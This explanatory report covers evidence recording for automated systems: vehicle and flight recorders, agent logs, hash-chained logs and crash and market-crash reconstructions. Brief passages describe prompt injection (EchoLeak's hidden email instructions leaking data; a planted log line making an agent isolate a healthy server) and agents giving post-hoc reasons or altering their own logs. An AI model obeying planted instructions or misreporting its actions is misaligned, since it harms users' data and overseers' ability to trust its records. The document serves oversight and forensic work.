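In a thought experiment called the *Molly problem*, an empty self-driving car hits a young girl, Molly, as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Researchers at ADA Innovation Lab and the Technical University of Munich formalised the problem, and a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has used it in a survey on what the public expects of driving software after a collision. The group asks people whether the software should be able to recall when it identified the risk, whether and when it detected Molly, whether it recognised her as a human, and what it did to avoid her.

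This is a useful test of a recorder because nobody can supply what the recorder misses. A standard US recorder would probably fail by storing nothing. Even if an airbag had fired, a reviewer could use the record to answer only part of the last question: whether and roughly when the car braked.

To pass, a car needs a *decision log*, in which the surrounding software records the system's inputs, internal outputs and actions as they happen. The inputs matter as much as the outputs. Suppose the log shows that the software first classified Molly as a person 0.4 seconds before impact. Without the camera images, reviewers cannot tell whether she had just stepped out from behind a van or had been in plain view for three seconds while the software misclassified her as a signpost.

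*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that, if there are no witnesses, only an accurate history of the car's actions and explanations could help investigators. Storing an explanation before the impact prevents the outcome from influencing it, but does not make the explanation faithful.

### Recorders for automated driving

The UN separately requires automated cars to have a *data storage system for automated driving*. In its basic form, this system records who was driving by storing the time and position whenever the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or is overridden by the driver. Alhabib and Yadav point out that a crash recorder is little help in assigning liability without this information. The information adds almost nothing in Molly's case, since the car was empty.

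The requirement has since grown. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 requires vehicles to carry the storage system and make safety-relevant data available for oversight. An April correction to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, but the forum's experts amended the recording specifications again before adoption. If the adopted version kept the image requirement, reviewers of a case like Molly's could see when she came into view, provided that the impact set off the trigger.

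The United States has not adopted the requirement. NHTSA treats crash recorders and data storage for automated driving as separate subjects. It says a US vote for a global rule on data storage for automated driving would require it to begin its own rulemaking, but not to reach any particular result.

China's crash recorder standard, GB 39732-2020, requires at least 5 seconds of data at 2 readings a second, as the US rule did before 2024. A newer Chinese standard, GB 44497-2024, covers data recording for automated driving and has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

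### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

Aircraft recorders avoid the trigger problem by recording all the time. A large airliner's flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of data. In the United States, large airliners built since August 2002 must record at least 88 kinds of data, including the pilots' control inputs, the autopilot's modes and the instructions from the collision avoidance system. A near miss therefore leaves the same kind of record as a crash, if someone downloads it before the recorder overwrites it.

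| Recorder | Data kept | Evidence of the reason for an action |
|---|---|---|
| US crash recorder, old standard | 5 seconds, 2 readings a second | Pedal use; steering in some cars |
| US crash recorder, new standard | 20 seconds, 10 readings a second | The same, in more detail |
| Chinese crash recorder | At least 5 seconds, 2 readings a second | Much the same as the old US standard |
| UN storage for automated driving | Log of control changes; 14 seconds of images in the April 2026 draft | Who was driving; what the cameras saw |
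| Airliner's flight data recorder | At least 25 hours, continuously | Control inputs, autopilot modes, collision avoidance instructions |

An airliner also carries a cockpit voice recorder, which often captures the crew's reasons because pilots talk to each other while they decide what to do. Driving software has no such conversation, so its designers have to choose which internal outputs to store.

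Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who work on robot ethics, proposed in 2017 that every robot carry an *ethical black box* to continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states. *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (2018) likewise suggests extending car recorders to robots and AI in general.

The hard part is deciding what is "relevant". If a robot follows written rules, the recorder can store which rule fired. But a neural network produces millions of intermediate numbers for each decision, and none of them is labeled as the reason. It may be more useful to store the inputs and the exact software version, so that engineers can rerun the decision.

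### What to keep from a software agent

An agent that defends a network leaves a different trail, because it takes many steps and chooses its own evidence along the way. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what investigators need after an attack on an agent. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, drew up a similar list for any incident in which an agent causes harm. The main items are these:

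| What to keep | What reviewers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Everything in the model's context at each step, such as instructions, messages and retrieved files | Whether the agent had the facts it needed, and whether someone had planted instructions |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and the response | What the agent did, and whether it looked at evidence first |
| Versions of the model, surrounding code and tools, and settings such as random seeds | Whether an update changed the behaviour, and how to rerun the case |
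| Permissions, the identity used for each call, and who delegated the task | Whether the action was allowed, and on whose authority |
| Everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory | Whether something stored in an earlier session influenced the action |

Pustozerova and colleagues stress that the context may exist only while the agent is running. For example, an intruder might plant a false line in a log file, causing an agent to isolate a healthy server, and then delete the line. If the record holds only the file's name, a reviewer who opens the file will find nothing wrong and conclude that the agent acted without evidence. The record therefore has to include the text the agent read.

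The record should also distinguish what the agent could do from what it did. An agent may have permission to reset every account in a company and use it once, on the right account. That reset would be justified, but the permission may still be too broad.

In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that could let a malicious email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or had identified them as hostile and complied anyway. These failures may need different fixes. To find out which had happened, they wanted records that outsiders don't have: the full activity log, the model's stated reasoning and the history of changes to the defences.

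### Logs written by the system and reasons written by the agent

A record of an agent's actions can come from the software around it or from the agent itself. Software that passes the agent's commands to the network can store each exact command, regardless of what the agent writes about it. A field labelled "reason" contains whatever text the model generated when prompted to fill it in.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a system that keeps both the agent's own account and an independent record of its actions. At each step, the agent writes down its intention, what it observed and what it inferred. Three independent programs log its tool requests, shell commands and file changes, and store the logs in a directory the agent cannot alter. After the session, another program compares the two records and scores how well they match. For example,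 a mismatch occurs when the agent reports a search in the Montreal region but the request went to Ashburn.

Their main argument for having the agent write down its reasons is that the same action can have different motives. Two runs of an agent might both check a database's network listener, one because it is working through a fixed list and the other because it noticed a code in an error message. The surrounding software would receive identical tool calls, so only the agent's text could record the difference.

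But the text could be a post-hoc rationalization, as Vispute and Kadam acknowledge. Their comparison can catch an agent that reports an action it did not take, but it cannot show that a stated intention caused an action. Reviewers should therefore store records of actions separately from stated reasons and label both clearly. If a single timeline mixes "isolated server 14" with "because it was infected", the first statement makes the second seem more credible.

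The interceptors have gaps too. A log of shell commands shows that the agent started a script, but not everything the script then did, so engineers also have to record traffic entering and leaving the machine.

### Clocks

Reviewers must know which of two events came first before they can say that one caused the other. Financial regulators have set precise limits on clock error because orders from different firms can arrive within a fraction of a millisecond of each other. EU rules require firms engaged in high-frequency trading to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of coordinated universal time. US rules for the consolidated audit trail, a database of orders and trades, allow brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds for electronic orders.

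If two brokers' clocks can each be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, reviewers cannot tell which of two events came first when the brokers' timestamps are less than 100 milliseconds apart. An order stamped 80 milliseconds after a price fall may have come before it, and may have helped cause it. Recording the timestamps more precisely does not fix this, but limiting each clock's error to 100 microseconds reduces the uncertain gap to 0.2 milliseconds.

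Agents that work across several machines have the same problem, and Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the difficulties of reporting incidents. In the QNET case from the previous section, Microsoft's published timeline gives times only to the second, so it does not show which of the two detectors raised its alert first. To avoid relying on clocks alone, engineers can give each request a number and copy that number into everything that follows from the request. Reviewers can then match a response to its request even if the response has the earlier timestamp.

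### Making changes to a log visible

Someone responsible for a bad outcome may want to change the record. In its comments on the US rule, a group from the engineering body IEEE warned that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to delete or copy crash data, and asked for a lock with encrypted digital keys. NHTSA declined because the lock was outside the scope of the rule. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs.

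A *tamper-evident* log does not prevent changes but makes them detectable. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any data into a short code that changes completely if the data change at all. The software calculates a code for each log entry rₙ from the entry itself and the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

If someone alters entry 40 of 100, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all 61 codes from entry 40 onwards, or delete the last entries. The software should therefore send the latest code at regular intervals to someone outside the organisation, who can later show what it was.

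Some designs for cars distribute the evidence more widely. Alhabib and Yadav describe a car that uploads its crash data to a cloud server and sends proof of storage to nearby vehicles. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposes a shared ledger, partly because data held on a single recorder can't be restored if that recorder is damaged.

A hash chain proves that an entry has not changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If a faulty sensor wrongly reported an empty road, the log will preserve that error. An attacker may also avoid the log by acting in ways it does not cover.

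### Storage and privacy

Crash recorders store so little partly because sensor data take up so much space. Alhabib and Yadav give rates of 20 to 40 megabytes a second for a car's cameras and 10 to 70 for its laser scanners. Twenty seconds of both would take 0.6 to 2.2 gigabytes, and an hour would take 108 to 396 gigabytes. Seven series of 201 readings, at one byte per reading, take 1.4 kilobytes, which is at least 400,000 times less than the twenty seconds of sensor data.

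Engineers can save space by keeping only the interesting parts of a recording. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a "Smart Black Box" that estimates the value of each stretch of data and discards the least valuable. This estimate may repeat the system's own mistake. If the software failed to detect Molly, it may also rate the seconds before the impact as uneventful. A safer design would keep a brief overlapping buffer of all the data and let a separate trigger, such as a contact sensor, save it.

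Agent logs are smaller, but they contain what people wrote, and may include private emails, customer records and passwords. The list from Pustozerova and colleagues includes the authentication tokens that an agent used, which would make the log worth stealing. A log could instead hold a hash of each token, which would show which token the agent used without letting anyone reuse it.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and publishing only redacted versions. Deleting logs early protects users but can destroy the evidence of a slow attack. If someone plants false information in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in September, an operator who deletes logs after six months will have lost the record of where the information came from.

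The law can also give ownership of the record to someone whom the data could implicate. In the United States, crash recorder data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others need consent, a court order or another legal exception to retrieve them. This protects private drivers from insurers and manufacturers. But if a robotaxi company owns the car that hit Molly, it also owns the crash data that investigators need to judge its system.

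## Reconstructing what a vehicle or aircraft did

After a crash, investigators may have a company's decision log, a crash recorder, dashcam video and phone records. Each was made for a different purpose, and often someone with an interest in the result holds it. Investigators turn these into a reconstruction in roughly this order:

1. *Secure the data.* They copy every memory chip before anyone switches a device on, and ask companies to keep whatever the vehicle has uploaded.
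2. *Align the clocks.* They find an event that appears in several records, such as the impact, and measure everything else from it.
3. *Build a timeline.* At this stage they write down only what happened and when.
4. *List candidate causes*, including dull ones such as worn brakes.
5. *Rule candidates out*, with tests or with records that contradict them.
6. *State what remains unknown.*

Investigators need a test for what counts as a cause. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian transport safety agency's report on an airliner that pitched down by itself, defines a contributing factor as something without which the accident would probably not have happened, or would have done less harm. Most accidents have several causes by this test, and singling out one of them is a separate decision.

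### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had built the car from a Volvo SUV, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The driving software stored what it detected, how it classified each object and where it expected the object to go. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets these entries against the time of impact:

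| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
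| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

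The software detected her early but kept predicting the wrong path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, explains why. The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever the type changed. Detecting that someone is moving across a road takes at least two positions, and each new label left the software with one. It therefore treated her as stationary or, once a label had lasted long enough, assumed that she would travel along her lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, its designers had not given pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but the software could still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed if the label had stayed the same.

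At the first detection, the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away and travelling at 44 mph. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², so the car had about 4 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m away, based on its recorded speeds, and would have needed about 27 m to stop within Uber's limit.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, although the software did not alert her. Removing the delay alone would have changed little. Uber had designed the software to brake hard only if this would avoid the collision entirely, and by 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within the limit could no longer do that. Without the delay, the software would have sounded the same alert and planned the same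 gradual slowdown one second earlier, and an average driver needs about a second to respond to something unexpected.

The limits on braking mattered more. Police calculated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 m to stop, slightly less than the distance it had. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so a collision was still likely, but at a much lower speed.

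The investigators used only stored values and the documented design to work out how the software failed. An explanation generated by the car, such as "I slowed because a bicycle entered my lane", would have matched the last entries in the log but left out the discarded positions.

The logs also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. A streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and the camera facing her showed her looking down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact.

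### What the Tempe evidence could not settle

Video can mislead investigators too. In the dashcam footage, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, so a viewer might conclude that it was too dark for anyone to react in time. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably better there than in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That distance is probably longer than it would be for a driver who wasn't expecting her, because the officer knew where to look and was travelling at only 5 mph, but it is almost twice the distance at which the software first detected the woman.

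The NTSB also ruled out mechanical faults and operator fatigue, inexperience and impairment. The exclusion of impairment is weaker than the others because a police specialist who examined the operator saw no reason to test her for alcohol or drugs, and Uber did not follow its own policy of testing operators after a crash.

Uber supplied the decision log and a playback of the sensor data. Investigators found that the car's recorded movements matched data from Volvo's own control modules. But the Volvo modules did not store classifications, so the entries that explain the crash come only from Uber. Uber's chief of staff for self-driving also belonged to the NTSB group that studied the automation. The entries were damaging to Uber, so the company is less likely to have altered them, but this is weaker evidence than an independent record would be.

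Both companies then tested whether other software would have prevented the crash. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber had changed many things in the new version, so engineers would have to rerun the recording with one thing changed at a time to find out which change mattered.

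A communication delay made it unclear whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel. Investigators also could not determine whether the woman failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to stop.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Someone who wanted to fix the software would put the discarded positions first, based on the same timeline.

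### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its flight computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw passengers who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

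The computers were responding to false readings of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift, so a computer that receives a very high reading has good reason to lower the nose. The aircraft had three independent units measuring it. According to the ATSB, the flight computers processed the readings like this:

- If all three readings agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
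- If the first or second reading differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored the new data and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

FlightGlobal reports that this filter had a gap because the computers treated a new spike as valid data after the 1.2 seconds had passed. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the first unit briefly reports 50. The computers hold the last good value, and if the next readings are normal, the spike has no effect. But if the same unit reports 50 again exactly as the 1.2 seconds run out, the computers accept the false value. On flight 72, one unit had been producing spikes for two minutes before two of them came 1.2 seconds apart.

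This part of the explanation is as complete as the one for Tempe. The filter was a short written rule, and investigators could compare it with the recorded spikes. Airbus's engineers had nevertheless missed the gap when they developed the system in 1991 and 1992, despite peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations. The gap had caused no other dive in more than 28 million flight hours.

The investigators were much less successful in explaining why the unit produced spikes. Its processor had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another, as if an altitude were sent out as an angle, but the ATSB could not determine exactly how this happened. The unit marked the resulting air data as valid and gave the crew no relevant fault message.

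The ATSB considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval communication station near where the aircraft landed. It found each of these unlikely. The remaining candidate was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip in the processor, but the ATSB said there was too little evidence to tell whether this had happened. Ruling out the other causes did not prove this one, because nobody could know that the list was complete.

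The fault also left investigators little to examine. The unit worked normally after a restart, and there were only three known cases in over 128 million hours of operation. Two of them involved the same unit, two years apart, which fits the ATSB's view that a rare trigger combined with a slight weakness in the hardware.

A full record therefore let investigators trace the dive to the false readings and the filter, but they couldn't determine what caused the false readings. This was still enough for Airbus to prevent a repeat by redesigning the filter so that such spikes could no longer push the nose down, whatever caused them. The manufacturer of the faulty unit didn't know which mechanism to remove, so it improved the unit's ability to detect the failure instead.

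### Who holds the evidence

In both of these investigations, the people who needed the data received it, but they did not after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he looked away from the road to pick up a dropped phone. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that his car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

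The car had saved a "collision snapshot", a file with camera video and other data from before the crash. Electrek (2025), which is sharply critical of Tesla but draws on the trial transcript, reports that the car uploaded this file to Tesla within about three minutes and deleted its own copy. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report more precisely that the car marked the file for deletion, as Teslas routinely did, and that the contents remained on the chip. For years afterwards, Tesla told the police and the victims' lawyers that it did not have the data.

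About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data from the screen's computer and told him that it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the victims' side, said that switching the computer on starts automatic processes, such as software updates, which can overwrite deleted files.

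In 2024 the victims' lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker called greentheonly, who had long been recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected, and the two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a forensic copy. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with a confirmation that Tesla's server had received the snapshot. The confirmation mattered as much as the video because it proved that a second copy had existed outside the car.

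Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company had thought it did not have the file and later found that it did. He called its handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. A Tesla engineering manager testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on the server. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's statement in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The victims' lawyers believed Tesla had hidden the file deliberately. The judge did not find enough evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to repay what they had spent on recovering the file.

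The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, and planned a path straight through the parked truck. Tesla said this proved that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, while the victims' lawyers said it proved that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

The distances alone do not support Tesla's claim. At 60 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 147 feet to stop, so a driver who first noticed the truck at 170 feet would have had about a quarter of a second to start braking. Tesla's argument holds only if McGee could have seen the stop sign, or the signs and reflectors at the end of the road, much earlier. The car itself could still have made the impact milder, since full braking from 116 feet would have cut its speed from 60 mph to about 28 mph.

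In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技.

Investigators can avoid some of these problems by copying the chips before switching anything on and keeping a list of everywhere the data went. But they may still need the manufacturer's help. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since restricted access to its crash data further, and that he could not recover the file if the same crash happened today.

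### Tools that search recordings for causes

Even when nobody withholds the data, there may be too much for a person to read. The parts of an automated driving system exchange more than 100 messages a second, and one planning message can contain over a thousand numbers. In 2024, two research teams published tools that automatically search recordings of these messages. The tools work on conventional driving software, in which separate components detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car.

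*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses a recording in much the same order as human investigators would. It first aligns the messages by dividing the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds. If a component sent nothing during a frame, the tool carries its last message forward. It then discards the parts unrelated to the accident, which removed 62 per cent of the recordings on average. In the remaining frames, it looks for breaches of safety rules taken from California's traffic laws and driver's handbook, and compares the car's planned movement over time with the movements of nearby vehicles to identify what went wrong.

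The team tested the tool on simulated crashes involving Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The tool named at least one cause in 103 of 110 recordings (93.64 per cent). This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody had independently established the true causes. The most common finding, "vehicle out of control", also came up 103 times, and a label that fits almost every crash doesn't help engineers much.

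A second test is more informative because Sun and colleagues deliberately put faults into the software, so they knew what the tool should find. They collected 1,206 crash recordings, and the tool correctly identified the causal events in 96.44 per cent of crashes triggered by prediction faults and 85.73 per cent of those triggered by planning faults.

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe a tool that reruns a simulated crash with one component replaced by a version that always gives the correct output. If the crash no longer happens, the original component was probably at fault. The tool then narrows the search to a single message from that component. It identified the right component in every test and the right message in over 98 per cent, usually within 20 minutes.

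Wan and colleagues use the Tempe crash to show why such a tool would help. They argue that engineers can't tell from the log alone whether the wrong path came from the changing classifications or from a flaw in the prediction software. But the replacement test might not settle this either. With perfect classification, the software could have measured the woman's movement and predicted that she would cross, but perfect prediction software would have predicted this however she was classified. Either replacement might have prevented the crash, so engineers would still have to decide which component to call faulty.

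The method also depends on the simulator, which has the exact position of every object and can therefore supply the correct output. After a real crash, investigators would first have to rebuild the scene from sensor data that may contain the error they are looking for. The method would be even harder to apply to a driving language model, a single model that turns camera images into both text about the scene and a planned path. Such a model may have no separate prediction component to replace.

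## Reconstructing trading halts and network lockdowns

When Uber reran its recording of the Tempe crash through newer software, the woman in the recording crossed the road exactly as before. This was a reasonable simplification, because braking a few seconds earlier would hardly have changed where she was walking. The same simplification doesn't work for a market, because when an exchange stops trading for five seconds, thousands of traders and trading programs change their orders in response. To find out what would have happened without the pause, investigators would have to know how all of them would have behaved, which no recording can show.

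*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes further obstacles. Analysts can't see the specifications of the active trading algorithms or recover what the human traders were planning, and they usually face several possible causes acting at once.

Network defence has the same difficulty, because isolating a machine stops any intruder, along with the behaviour that would have proved there was one. If nothing more happens, either the isolation worked or there was never an attack. An intruder may also have deleted or changed records before the isolation, and a tamper-evident log reveals this only for the entries it covers.

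### The market crash of 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" began on an afternoon when American share prices had already been falling for hours. At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The table combines the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, with Aldrich and colleagues' account and Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate for CME, the exchange where the contracts trade.

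| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The gradual fall in the futures price becomes a steep one |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number at the start of the day; the price drops 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75 |
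| About 2:48:30 | The price reaches 1,097 |
| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at one cent, down from $39.98 three minutes earlier; by 2:50 they are back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The futures price is almost back to its level before the drop |

The selling program itself followed a simple rule, but how fast it sold depended on how much everyone else was trading. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and 60,000 in the next, because nervous traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The program's target then rises from 1,800 contracts a minute to 5,400, although no new buyers have arrived.

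The pause in trading is much easier to explain than the fall in price. Many traders leave stop orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a set level, and each sale can set off the next. CME's software checks whether such a cascade would move the price by more than 6 points. If so, it stops all trades for five seconds and then reopens the market with an auction. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. This reason for the halt is undisputed in the competing accounts of the crash.

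Whether the pause also caused the recovery is less certain. CME Group (2010) says the pause let traders supply the missing orders, which led to the rally. The timing fits, but CME was praising its own safeguard, and the labelling of trade reports changed at almost the same moment. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund had been increasingly delayed since about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders who had stopped buying because they could not tell old prices from new ones may have returned once they could.

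Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and allow that the pause may have been needed to correct the reports. Two changes came close together, and the crash happened only once, so better clocks would not separate the effects of the two changes.

### Who or what caused the fall

The fall took about four minutes. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), staff of the two US regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, published preliminary findings 12 days later and full findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. They named the large sell order as the trigger, in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers.

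Waddell & Reed disagreed, arguing in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that its trade was not driving the futures price down because the price rose during the trade. But the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause, so if it continued afterwards, it was selling as the price recovered. This weakens the company's argument, since the recovery would not rule out harm from selling the first 35,000. Continued selling during the recovery would still suggest that the order was harmful only while buyers were scarce, and therefore that it does not fully explain the crash.

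Many people blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, for withdrawing when they were needed. Kirilenko and colleagues could test this because they had records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. They compared how the fastest traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, on 6 May and on the three days before. That relationship did not change for the fastest traders during the crash, but it did for slower intermediaries, which the study calls market makers.

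The claim that the fastest traders abandoned the futures market does not fit the data, but they did not rescue it either. The combined holdings of both groups never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while Waddell & Reed was trying to sell 75,000. The study covers one futures contract, so it cannot show what the same firms did in individual shares. It is also not an independent check on the official report, because the report drew on an early version of the study and Kirilenko and colleagues had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

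In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. It accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that other traders will react to false supply or demand. Sarao settled the CFTC's case in 2016, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) sets out the findings he admitted. On 6 May his program kept up to 3,600 contracts on offer for more than two hours, and these made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders. He switched it off at 2:40 pm, a minute or two before the steep fall, but went on placing other spoof orders until 2:45.

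The order establishes that Sarao manipulated prices that day, but it makes a more limited claim about the crash. It states that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and cites the regulators' finding that such an imbalance helped drain the market of buyers. Sarao accepted the order without a trial and promised never to deny its contents in public, so nobody tested the regulators' finding in cross-examination.

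Aldrich and colleagues tested that link using the full record of orders and found it weak. An excess of sell orders well away from the current price, where Sarao placed his, hardly predicted later price changes. They conclude that the crash would probably have happened without him, applying the same kind of test that Australian investigators used for the Qantas dive. Sarao's history also supports this conclusion, since he activated the program 3,653 times over several years and only one of those days became the flash crash. But he used it for unusually long on 6 May, and another firm's algorithm may have been tracking distant orders and reacting to them. Aldrich and colleagues say that nobody can rule this out afterwards.

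When a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in 2020, the Los Angeles Times still reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) examine the connections between markets. Normally, when a fund is cheaper than the equivalent futures in another market, traders buy the fund and sell the futures, which spreads a large sale across many venues. Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, so the seller had to rely on the traders left in one market. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the research adds that the shares in which the connection broke first were also the first to crash. That order fits the theory, but frightened traders might also have stopped linking the markets because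 prices were already moving strangely.

The records showed when and how much each party traded, and they ruled out a general withdrawal by the fastest traders in the futures market. The large order, the spoofing and the break between markets all happened that afternoon, so each is a plausible explanation, but the records could not show whether removing any one of them would have prevented the crash.

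### Over a thousand pauses in one day

After the flash crash, US exchanges adopted the price bands for individual shares described earlier. On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, these bands led to 1,278 trading pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016).

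A reviewer can explain any one of these pauses by checking the price against the band. It is much harder to explain why 327 products paused more than three times each on average while 80 per cent of such products did not pause.

The New York Stock Exchange's slow opening on volatile days explains some of it. People there help to set the opening prices, which takes time. By 9:35 am, five minutes after the official start, trading had opened in only 38 per cent of the exchange's S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC summary reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Traders therefore had to price funds without reliable prices for the shares inside them. But late openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung sharply, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

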